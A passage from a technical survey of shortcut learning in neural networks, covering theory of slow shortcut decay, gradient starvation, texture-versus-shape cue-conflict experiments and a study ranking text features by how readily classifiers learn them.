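| 1,000 | 5.32 | 2.27 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 7.60 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.20 | 2.30 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 19.11 | 2.30 | 0.12 |

The last column shows which new pictures the classifier would get wrong. If a cow on sand has only a fraction *f* of the core signal in the training cows, its margin is *fu* − *s*, which is negative whenever *f* is below *s*/*u*. At *t* = 1,000, the classifier gets every cow on sand wrong if its core signal is less than 43% as strong as in training. Training a million times as long lowers that threshold to 12%. The shortcut's share of the weights does go to zero, as the max-margin theory predicts, but too slowly for longer training to be a practical way to remove it.

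Nagarajan and colleagues proved a more general theorem for linear classifiers with multidimensional core features. It assumes that the core features have the same distribution in the majority examples as in the counterexamples. The counterexamples are then exactly as hard as the rest, which rules out the geometric skew of the previous section. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's still falls only as 1/ln *t*. In the informal version of the theorem, the ratio is at most a constant times ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)/ln *t*, and at least a constant times ln[(2 − *q*)/(1 + √(*q*(1 − *q*)))]/ln *t*.

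Both bounds are zero at *q* = 50%, where the shortcut has no correlation with the label, and both grow as *q* falls. They differ in how much *q* matters once it is small. Lowering *q* from 1% to 0.1% raises the logarithm in the upper bound from 4.60 to 6.91, but the one in the lower bound only from 0.59 to 0.66. The theorem therefore establishes that the decay is slow much more firmly than it establishes how the decay depends on the number of counterexamples.

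Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause of failure a *statistical skew*. In the first steps, all examples have about the same loss, so the push on the shortcut is proportional to the majority's share minus the counterexamples' share, or 1 − 2*q*. Later steps could correct this mistake, but by then the gradients are tiny. The same thing happened when they trained on the four-point dataset with ordinary logistic loss, using 2,048 examples in batches of 32. The shortcut's share of the weights seemed to level off, at a higher value when the correlation was stronger.

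### Repeating the majority examples

Unlike a geometric skew, a statistical skew depends on how often each example occurs. Nagarajan and colleagues used this difference to separate the two in neural networks. They took 30,000 handwritten digits, again split into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and made two copies of each. An added image channel pointed to the correct label in one copy and the wrong label in the other, so the shortcut was uncorrelated with the label across these 60,000 images. They then repeated the copies with the correct pointer until these outnumbered the counterexamples 10 to 1, which gave 330,000 images and a *q* of about 9%.

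When the shortcut's strength or its correlation with the label changed, a fully connected network trained on the larger set was less robust than one trained on the smaller set. The team found the same with a ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs. They made ten copies of each of 5,000 photographs, gave each copy a different class's pattern of coloured lines, and then repeated the copies whose pattern matched their class until the ratio was again 10 to 1.

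These experiments are good evidence that frequency itself matters. The counterexamples include every picture in the dataset, so a shortage of hard ones can't explain the difference. It is less clear that the extra reliance would fade with very long training, as it does in the linear theory, because a deep network can have many max-margin solutions and the repeated examples might steer it towards a different one. The ResNet also remained somewhat sensitive to the shortcut when trained on the uncorrelated set, which neither skew explains. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to how networks learn features.

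They tracked the slow decay more directly in a linear classifier that predicted obesity from measurements such as height and weight, with public transport use as the shortcut. The training data contained 500 examples, and many of the majority examples were repeats. The shortcut's weight slowly approached its limit near zero in runs of up to 10,000 passes through the data, far more than the classifier needed to fit every example. The weight approached this limit more slowly when majority examples made up 85% of the data than when they made up 75%.

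### How a shortcut slows the learning of the core feature

In the four-point model, the average push on the core feature is ½ at the start of training. Suppose the classifier learns the shortcut before learning anything about the core feature, so that *s* reaches ln((1 − *q*)/*q*). The push on the core feature then falls to 2*q*(1 − *q*). For *q* = 1%, this is 0.0198, about 25 times weaker than at the start. Half of the remaining push comes from the counterexamples, which are few, and half from the majority examples, which the classifier already predicts correctly with high confidence.

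*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. The paper considers a class in which every example has one feature and only some have another, and shows that the more common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. The examples with the rarer feature already have a low loss because the network classifies them by the common one.

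Pezeshki and colleagues, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane, using two arrangements of the points. In one, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, and the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, penalties on the weights, a different optimiser and a different network design didn't change this.

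The straight-line arrangement corresponds to a shortcut with no counterexamples, since the easy feature alone fits all the data. The other arrangement is closer to a dataset with a small *q*, and there the network also learned the harder feature. The demonstration therefore explains why a network might ignore a core feature when *q* is zero. A few counterexamples can keep the gradient from vanishing, but that doesn't tell us how long the core feature takes to catch up with the easy one, and training does not push the network to drop the easy feature once it has.

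### The shortcut's head start

The number of counterexamples also hardly affects how fast the shortcut gains its lead. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analysed the first training steps of a two-layer network with squared error. Each input in their model is the sum of a core feature, a shortcut feature at right angles to it, and random noise. Their proof relies on an earlier result that such a network behaves almost like a linear model at the beginning of training.

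In this early phase, both features' contributions to the output grow in proportion to time. By their formulas, with two equally common classes, the shortcut's contribution is (1 − 2*q*) × (*size of shortcut*/*size of core feature*)² times as large as the core feature's. Doubling the size of the shortcut quadruples this ratio, while reducing *q* from 5% to 1% raises it by only about 9%. In the four-point model, the same reduction makes the push on the core feature nearly five times weaker once the shortcut has settled. The number of counterexamples thus affects how fast a network recovers from a strong shortcut much more than how fast it picks one up.

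The theory also predicts that majority examples and counterexamples soon receive visibly different outputs if the shortcut is strong enough compared with the noise. Yang and colleagues saw this in a small image network trained on coloured handwritten digits. During the first two passes through the data, the network's output for majority examples depended almost entirely on colour, and a clustering program could separate the groups by their outputs. When 99.5% of the examples in each class shared that class's colour, they report a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% for standard training.

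A second theorem describes the end of the nearly linear phase. If the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature, relative to their sizes, the core feature contributes little to the output for majority examples. When the shortcut has a tenth of the core feature's relative noise, the bound on this contribution is about 0.14, where the correct output is 1. The theorem requires the counterexamples' share of the data to shrink toward zero as the training set grows. It also requires a noisy core feature, and Ye and colleagues showed with their formula that even the best linear classifier for the training data would then rely on the shortcut. The theorem therefore explains less about Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label, than about tasks with an unreliable core feature.

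Yang and colleagues argue that the shortcut's contribution then lasts for the rest of training, because the loss on most examples is already close to zero and the network can overfit the few others. This agrees with the balance of pulls in the four-point model, but their theorems cover only the early phase.

### A core feature that the network has to build

In the four-point model, the core feature is a single number in the input. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a network that has to construct the core feature from its inputs. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so no weighted sum of the inputs can compute this rule. The third number is the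 shortcut, which equals the label except in a share *q* of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

The network has one layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by another weight and averages the results. Every training step uses a batch of new examples, so the network can't learn by memorising individual ones.

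Training begins with a very short phase in which each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. In the second phase, the two weights reinforce each other, and the shortcut grows exponentially. The core feature grows at a comparable rate, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly √*d*. By the end of this phase, the network's answer follows the shortcut on almost every input, and majority examples and counterexamples have margins of similar size and opposite sign.

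The third phase takes up most of training. The shortcut keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Its large margin suppresses the core feature partly through gradient starvation, because the gradient from a majority example shrinks roughly as e^(−γ), where γ is the typical margin.

The other happens inside the units. Inputs that begin with (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) have the same label, but they push a unit's weights on these two numbers in opposite directions. The pushes cancel unless the unit is on for one input and off for the other, which can happen only if its weighted sum is close to zero. A unit with a large weight on the shortcut rarely has a sum that close to zero, so its gradient carries little information about XOR.

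LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, after enough training to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on counterexamples as *d* grows. The main condition is that *q* shrinks faster than 1/log *d*. The proof needs this condition only for the third phase, where the shortcut keeps growing as long as e^(−γ) exceeds *q*. The theorem therefore covers a limit in which counterexamples become vanishingly rare. It describes the network at one stage of training and does not rule out that the core feature would catch up later.

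### How long the core feature takes to catch up

The evidence for constant *q* comes from simulations and a simplified model. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks of 10 hidden units on inputs with *d* = 100. For large enough *q*, the weights on the shortcut first grew and then shrank, and around step 500 several units began to learn XOR. Different units represented the two features, and more of them learned the core feature at higher *q*. In similar runs with 50 units, the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly. Even at large *q*, the shortcut's weights did not vanish. This is consistent with the four-point model, in which *s* falls as *u* grows but never reaches zero.

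The simplified model follows a single unit. It starts when the shortcut's weight has settled at √γ\*, with γ\* = ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which gives the same margin as the first row of the four-point table. From there the weight on the core feature grows exponentially at the rate *R* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)γ\*. The factor 2*q*(1 − *q*) is the weakened push from the discussion of gradient starvation. If the core feature's weight starts at *w*₀, it catches up with the shortcut's weight after a time

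τ\* = ln(√γ\*/*w*₀)/*R*.

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table gives the results for *w*₀ = 0.01. The step counts are for a learning rate of 0.05, which LaBonte and Muthukumar used in their smaller simulations.

| *q* | Growth rate *R* | Time to catch up | Steps at learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.396 | 13 | about 250 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 | about 1,200 |
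| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 | about 8,100 |

Reducing *q* from 10% to 0.1% makes the two weights take about 32 times as long to become equal. The starting weight matters less. At *q* = 1%, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the time from 59 to about 84 units. In this model, the margin on counterexamples is exactly zero when the two weights are equal, so it starts classifying counterexamples correctly at that point, while the shortcut's weight is still large.

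The formula is a guide to how the delay depends on *q*, but it isn't a forecast for a real network. It leaves out the core feature's effect on the margins, although LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this changes the time by no more than a constant that doesn't depend on *w*₀. A more serious simplification is that the model treats a version of an upper limit on the core feature's growth as the actual rate. The full analysis gives only that upper limit, so a real network could take much longer. The step counts also assume fresh examples throughout. With a fixed training set, a network might memorise its counterexamples before the core feature catches up, which would remove much of the remaining pressure against the shortcut.

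### Batch size and noisy inputs

So far, randomness in training has played almost no role. Most networks learn from small random batches of examples, whose gradients differ from the gradient over the full training set. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that this randomness favours the core feature.

The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, and that it trains with squared error. Each training example acts as a player whose strategy is to train mainly the core part or mainly the shortcut part. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss. Over time, more examples adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff, though examples occasionally switch at random.

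Under these rules, full-batch training ends with all examples pushing on the shortcut, while mini-batch training ends with all of them pushing on the core feature. If only one example in a full batch of 60,000 follows the core strategy, it has almost no influence on the update because all the others push on the shortcut. In a batch of 128, that example accounts for nearly 1% of the update. When several core examples land in the same batch by chance, their combined share is larger, so they can receive a high payoff even though their strategy is rare overall. The mini-batch theorem also requires that the network has already learned much of the shortcut, so that the core feature has more loss left to remove.

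Li, Gai and Zhang prove their theorems from the rules of the game, which they assume instead of deriving from gradient descent. They acknowledge that their batches only approximate real mini-batches. They checked whether a network with 32 units in its last hidden layer had separate parts for digit and colour by retraining the output weights, once to predict the digit class and once to predict the colour. The digit prediction used three units and the colour prediction used one. However, the retraining included a penalty that favours using few units, so it would tend to find small groups even if the features overlapped more widely in the network.

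The main experiment used coloured digits with *q* = 10%. After full-batch training, the gradients of individual examples still fell into groups by colour. After training with batches of 128, they fell into groups by digit. Test accuracy, on data with the same correlation as the training data, was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with mini-batches. Even if every error fell on a counterexample, the error rate on counterexamples would be 29% with full batches and 19% with mini-batches. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest. Smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, so a fair comparison has to match the number of updates as well as the number of passes.

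The XOR theorem, in which mini-batch training learns the shortcut, is only weak evidence against this. Its proof requires batches much larger than *d*, large enough for their gradients to stay close to the average over all possible data, with little of the randomness of small batches. Nagarajan and colleagues provide a stronger reason for doubt. They used batches of only 32 on the four-point dataset, and the shortcut's share of the weights still levelled off well above zero. Their classifier doesn't meet the assumptions of the game, because it had no separate parts for the two features, but the result does show that small batches alone are not enough to remove a shortcut.

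Li and colleagues also found that random noise in the pixels increased reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Colour was already the more prominent feature, accounting for 25% of the variation in the pixels against 17% for the digit class. In their equations, noise makes the learning of both features die out sooner. In one simulation that began with the shortcut ahead, the core feature overtook it under low noise but not under high noise. They prove the general trend only for noise above a certain level and a shortcut that starts far enough ahead.

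The equations include this effect of noise as an assumed rate at which useful updates decay. The proposed cause is that the network gradually fits the noise in individual pictures, which lowers the loss without teaching it anything about digits. The same thing can happen in the four-point model, where margin gained from accidental details reduces the gradient that the core feature needs to catch up with the shortcut.

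## Experiments that set texture, shape and text cues against each other

Theorists choose how strong each feature is in their theories of training, but researchers working with real photographs or text have to find out by experiment which feature a network uses. They usually build inputs in which two features indicate different labels and record which label the network returns. Most of this work compares shape with texture (a surface pattern such as fur), and two of the papers have titles that contradict each other.

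### Cats with elephant skin

The older paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018), is the main source of the texture-bias claim. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) were then the standard design for image classifiers. Their layers detect patterns in small patches of a picture and combine the results over larger and larger areas.

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, elephant and bottle. The texture photographs typically showed a patch of skin or fur, or many copies of a manufactured object side by side. The team kept only photographs that all four of their test networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 new pictures,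 such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

All four networks were trained on ImageNet. The volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer, and their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. A total of 97 people took part in the paper's nine experiments.

| | Answers that followed shape | Answers that followed texture |
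|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares leave out answers that matched neither cue, which can be numerous. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50 on 1,200 pictures of this kind. It returned the shape label for 11.7% of them, the texture label for 48.4% and some other label for the remaining 40%. Excluding that 40% gives a shape share of 19.5%.

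Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with every picture repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer helped to predict the label, and the network's shape share rose from 22% to 81%. The bias therefore depends heavily on the training data. Training on ordinary ImageNet does little to make a network learn the shape of a whole object, because small patches contain most of the information it needs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five for 70% of ImageNet pictures. When the team trained and tested the same design on the stylised pictures, that figure was 10%.

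Texture is less clearly a shortcut than the backgrounds in Waterbirds. ImageNet's labels don't include an object's texture, so *q* is unknown. For some classes, such as dog breeds with similar bodies, texture may help determine the correct label.

### How much texture the test pictures contain

Style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the entire picture, including the space around the cat. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, covered that space with white and retested an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it. Its shape share rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, and to as much as 89.1% when they also shrank the object. Their explanation is that texture fills an area while shape lies along edges, so halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its texture. The 89.1% figure rests on fewer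 answers, because only 42.7% of the answers for the smallest objects matched either cue, compared with 65.8% for the original pictures.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) describes a more gradual version of this test, with a white layer of adjustable opacity over the background. Networks classified by shape more often as the layer hid more of the background texture.

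Removing the background doesn't always reverse the result. Geirhos and colleagues had filled plain silhouettes with texture, and the networks still mostly followed texture. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as the edges of a cat's eyes, which style transfer preserves and a filled silhouette lacks. The same network can have a shape share of 22% on one set of pictures and 66% on another, so each figure describes the network and the pictures together.

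Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the pictures and the scoring. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the original cue-conflict pictures was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so people often couldn't tell which texture they were seeing. The scoring also restricts which labels a network can give. When Kim and colleagues allowed every ImageNet label, CNNs identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, restricting the labels is enough to raise shape's share of the shape and texture identifications from 16% to 40%.

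A ratio can also hide how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore made new pictures that isolate one cue at a time, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label among all labels. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. However, the new test compares how well the network recognises each cue alone, which does not necessarily predict which cue the network will follow when a picture contains both.

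### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experimental design used by Geirhos and colleagues. First, the texture pictures contain more than texture. A "chair texture" made from many chairs also contains colours and parts of chair outlines. Second, texture takes up a larger share of the picture because it covers the background as well as the object. Third, the human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

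Burgert and colleagues also object to inferring that a network depends on a cue because it follows that cue when cues conflict. A network can follow a cue because the cue is conspicuous, even if it could classify ordinary photographs well without it. They therefore removed cues from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy fell.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same pictures, using written category names instead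 of icons.

The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are later CNN designs. ViT is a vision transformer, a design in which distant parts of a picture can interact from the first layer. The CLIP model tested here is also a vision transformer, trained to match pictures with captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
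|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, classification depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them.

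The comparison between the ResNet-50's 80% and 28% is uneven because smoothing removed a smaller share of the texture than shuffling removed of the shape. When Burgert and colleagues measured these effects on a sample of pictures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left 18% of the shape. A stronger blur left only 35% of the texture but also removed a third of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves cause errors. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method can introduce such artefacts and that it reduces each cue without eliminating it.

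The rise from 28% to 62% after newer training should also be interpreted with care, because some modern training methods mask patches of the training pictures. This may make networks better at coping with shuffled patches without changing what they use in an intact picture. But the team also found large differences between kinds of data. ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and medical classifiers depended more on colour. Since the architecture was the same, these differences must come from the data and the task.

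### Is the preference built into the architecture?

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the original claim and rejects both methods as imperfect, because the cue-conflict pictures have texture in the background and the suppression method removes each cue only partly. For a cleaner test, Kayyam trained small networks on 28-by-28-pixel pictures in which every square contained a striped grating and every circle contained dots. The objects varied in size and position, so a network could classify the 5,000 training pictures by shape or by texture, but not by location.

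In the first of four test conditions, shape and texture agreed as in training, and all networks classified almost every picture correctly. In the second, the squares had dots and the circles had gratings. Accuracy, scored by shape, fell sharply because the networks followed texture. The other two conditions each removed one cue, and the networks did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam trained each type of network ten times, without the random alterations to training pictures that might have favoured one cue.

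Kayyam argues from this that the texture bias comes from the architecture and that more data will not remove it. Convolutional layers respond to small patches, and pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs, discards the exact positions that define a global shape. On this view, training on altered pictures can change a network's answers without changing the mechanism that produces them, so the bias will return when the data shift.

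The experiment supports a preference for texture better than it supports this explanation. Both cues predicted the label perfectly and *q* was zero, so nothing in the training data favoured shape. The single-cue comparison is also uneven, because the texture-only pictures were textured from edge to edge and so contained more texture than the training pictures. This doesn't affect the conflict condition, in which only the object was textured. More seriously, Kayyam reports that texture alone consistently gave higher accuracy than shape alone in a multilayer perceptron, where convolution can't be the cause because the network has no convolutional layers or pooling.

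Kayyam's best evidence that architecture matters comes from a CNN in which few units are active at once. Trained with the same data and loss as an ordinary CNN, it relied more on shape, but the improvement disappeared on textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing pictures. Capsule networks, one of the designs Kayyam recommends for representing how parts form a whole, have also had mixed success. Cue-conflict results in *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* contradict the expectation that these networks would favour shape more than CNNs do.

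CNNs can learn global shape when the labels require it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used large letters made up of many small copies of another letter, and trained CNNs to name either the large letter or the small one. A ResNet-50 and an AlexNet learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and the AlexNet needed less data and less training for the large letters than for the small ones. The researchers also raised a ResNet-50's shape share on the cue-conflict pictures from 19.5% to 62.2% without style transfer, by distorting the colours of ImageNet pictures, adding blur and noise, cropping the pictures less severely and training for longer. With these changes, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

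Burgert and colleagues and Kayyam disagree partly about what counts as shape. Both describe CNNs that classify largely from small regions of a picture. Burgert and colleagues call the contours in those regions local shape, whereas Kayyam argues in a position paper that being sensitive to such fragments does not amount to understanding global shape.

Their main results are also compatible, because they measure different things. Suppression tests measure how much accuracy depends on a cue in ordinary photographs, where several cues usually indicate the same label. A network with two adequate cues can lose either one and stay accurate. Conflict tests measure which cue decides the answer when the cues disagree, and the same network might classify by texture every time. Kayyam's experiments with small networks measure which of two equally predictive cues a new network comes to use. None of these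 tests measures how much the losing cue adds to the wrong label's logit, so a ResNet-50 with a shape share of 81% may still receive substantial misleading evidence from texture.

Researchers still disagree about whether better training can fix the problem in existing architectures. The evidence mostly favours Burgert and colleagues, because changing only the training of the same ResNet-50 design produced large shifts under both methods. But architecture probably has some effect, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept less than a quarter of their accuracy on finely shuffled pictures. The two sides also disagree about what a high score on those pictures means. Burgert and colleagues treat it as humanlike, because people kept 76% of their accuracy. Kayyam counts a vision transformer's tolerance of shuffling as a defect, because it suggests that the network hardly uses the arrangement of the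 parts.

### Separating availability from predictivity

A simpler explanation for many of these results is that networks favour whichever cue is easier to extract, whether shape or texture. Wolff and Wolff tested this with synthetic pictures containing simple features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. They defined each class by a pair of features and trained ResNet-18s, a smaller ResNet, to recognise the classes. They then combined features from different classes in one picture.

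The networks tended to predict the class of whichever feature covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the largest features and enlarged the smallest, the networks' order of preference reversed. With pixel counts matched, the networks showed no preference for shape, texture or colour. A feature had less influence when its hue varied more between images, or when it was missing from some training images of its class.

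A feature's pixel count affects its availability, and its absence from some training pictures lowers its predictivity. To study how availability and predictivity interact, Hermann and colleagues built data in which they could set each one separately. Every example began as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label in 90% of examples, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it in between 50% and 90%. They multiplied each number by its own amplification factor, placed the result along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two vectors to form the input. Amplification makes a feature a larger part of the input without changing its sign, so it raises availability but doesn't change predictivity.

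The researchers trained a network on 3,200 examples, then tested it on 900 combinations of the two numbers. They calculated how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature, and subtracted the same quantity for a statistically optimal classifier. The result was the network's *shortcut bias*.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues looked more closely at one such setting, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Networks with more layers had a larger shortcut bias. Networks without non-linear units had relatively little bias, even when the shortcut was much more available.

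They also derived an approximate rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer, whose units output zero for negative inputs. In that network, the shortcut has more influence than the core feature when

*a*ₛ*μ*ₛ > *a*꜀*μ*꜀.

Here *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* is its average value in examples labelled +1, which rises with its predictivity. *μ* is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right 60% of the time. The rule implies the following thresholds for a shortcut competing with a core feature of 90% predictivity.

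| Shortcut's predictivity | *μ*ₛ | Amplification at which the shortcut prevails, relative to the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | more than 1 |
| 85% | 1.04 | more than 1.24 |
| 70% | 0.52 | more than 2.44 |
| 60% | 0.25 | more than 5.06 |

The thresholds are illustrative. The derivation assumes that the features vary only slightly around their averages, and it replaces part of the network's formula with a quadratic approximation. Even then, the difference in influence appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity the team analysed. The rule therefore indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. The same analysis shows no difference in influence for a linear network.

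The effect also occurred in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture, using the circle's colour as the shortcut feature and the square's colour as the core feature. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet-18 showed a shortcut bias even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

They then trained ResNet-18s on pictures sampled from Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label and varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or taking out its colour raised accuracy on those pictures. These changes don't affect the share of counterexamples, *q*, so two datasets with the same *q* can produce very different reliance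 on the shortcut. This fits the theory of early training, in which a stronger feature gains its lead before the counterexamples have much effect.

### A tournament of text features

Availability is harder to define for text than for images, because a feature such as dishonesty can't be measured in pixels. A 2026 study measured the equivalent for text by making 37 features compete in pairs. The features included a passage's language, its formality, the presence of computer code and the presence of false claims.

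To compare language with code, for example, the researchers trained a classifier to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose. The training data had no counterexamples, so *q* was zero and either feature alone was enough to fit every passage. When they tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 allowed all four combinations. The researchers trained classifiers on each of these pairs in both arrangements (Spanish code against English prose, then Spanish prose against English code), which gave 1,326 contests.

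Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The researchers turned it into a classifier in two ways. For *fine-tuning*, they adjusted the model's weights until it returned the right label. For the *probe*, they left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations, averaged over the passage.

They scored each contest by the classifier's log-odds on the two kinds of test passage, which for two labels is the difference between the logits. They then gave each feature a number, its *strength*, chosen so that the difference between two features' strengths would predict the score of their contest, much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. To test the strengths, they left out one pair at a time and predicted its winner from the other contests. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

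Language and leetspeak, in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data paired an emotional tone with lying and a neutral tone with accuracy. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned classifier a neutral passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. The classifier put the passage in the neutral, accurate class with odds of about 270 to 1.

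These features are not always equally weak. All of them became stronger when the researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model, with the largest gain for harmful advice. Naming the weaker feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards it but barely affected probes.

For probes, a short calculation explains why one number per feature works so well. Suppose that one feature shifts a passage's average activation by a vector **a** or −**a**, and the other shifts it by **b** or −**b**. The training classes are then centred on **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, and a simple probe has weights in the direction **a** + **b**. A test passage that mixes the features sits at **a** − **b**, so its score is

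(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

The classifier therefore follows the feature that shifts the activations more, and a feature's strength is the square of the size of its shift. Yang and colleagues' formula for early training also has a feature's contribution growing with the square of its size. The measured shifts predicted feature strengths well in probes but much less well in fine-tuned classifiers, so fine-tuned classifiers must also use something that an average over the passage doesn't capture.

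A single rating also fails in some cases. The fine-tuned classifier learned mood when the training data contrasted confident, happy passages with hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. When two features had nearly equal strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every passage the same label.

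The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, and put the chance that their overall account is correct at about 80%. Humans designed the experiments, but AI systems carried out most of them, and no one reviewed the code in detail. The researchers' main concern is the data. One language model wrote most of the passages and another checked the labels, while the researchers read only a sample. An unnoticed difference between, say, the true and the false passages could have affected the ratings. Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner at close to chance, but a simple predictor based only on vocabulary was right about 67% of the time. Some of that accuracy is unavoidable because Spanish and English use different words.

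## Experiments that vary the number of counterexamples

A training set can be short of counterexamples in three ways: it may contain only a handful (a low count), they may make up a small part of the data (a low share, *q*), or they may be plentiful but similar (little variety). In theory, the balance between the gradients from majority examples and counterexamples during training depends on *q*, whereas the max-margin classifier depends on which counterexamples the set contains, and above all on whether any of them are hard. Experiments rarely separate count, share and variety, because the easiest way to raise *q* is to replace majority examples with new counterexamples, which also raises the count and usually the variety.

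### Between 0.2% and 5%

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) varied *q* in this way in *Learning from Failure*. They gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own colour, and each of the ten classes of photograph in CIFAR-10 its own type of corruption, a distortion of the whole picture. Each counterexample had the colour or corruption of another class. They made two versions of the corrupted photographs, with different sets of distortions, and tested the trained networks on new counterexamples.

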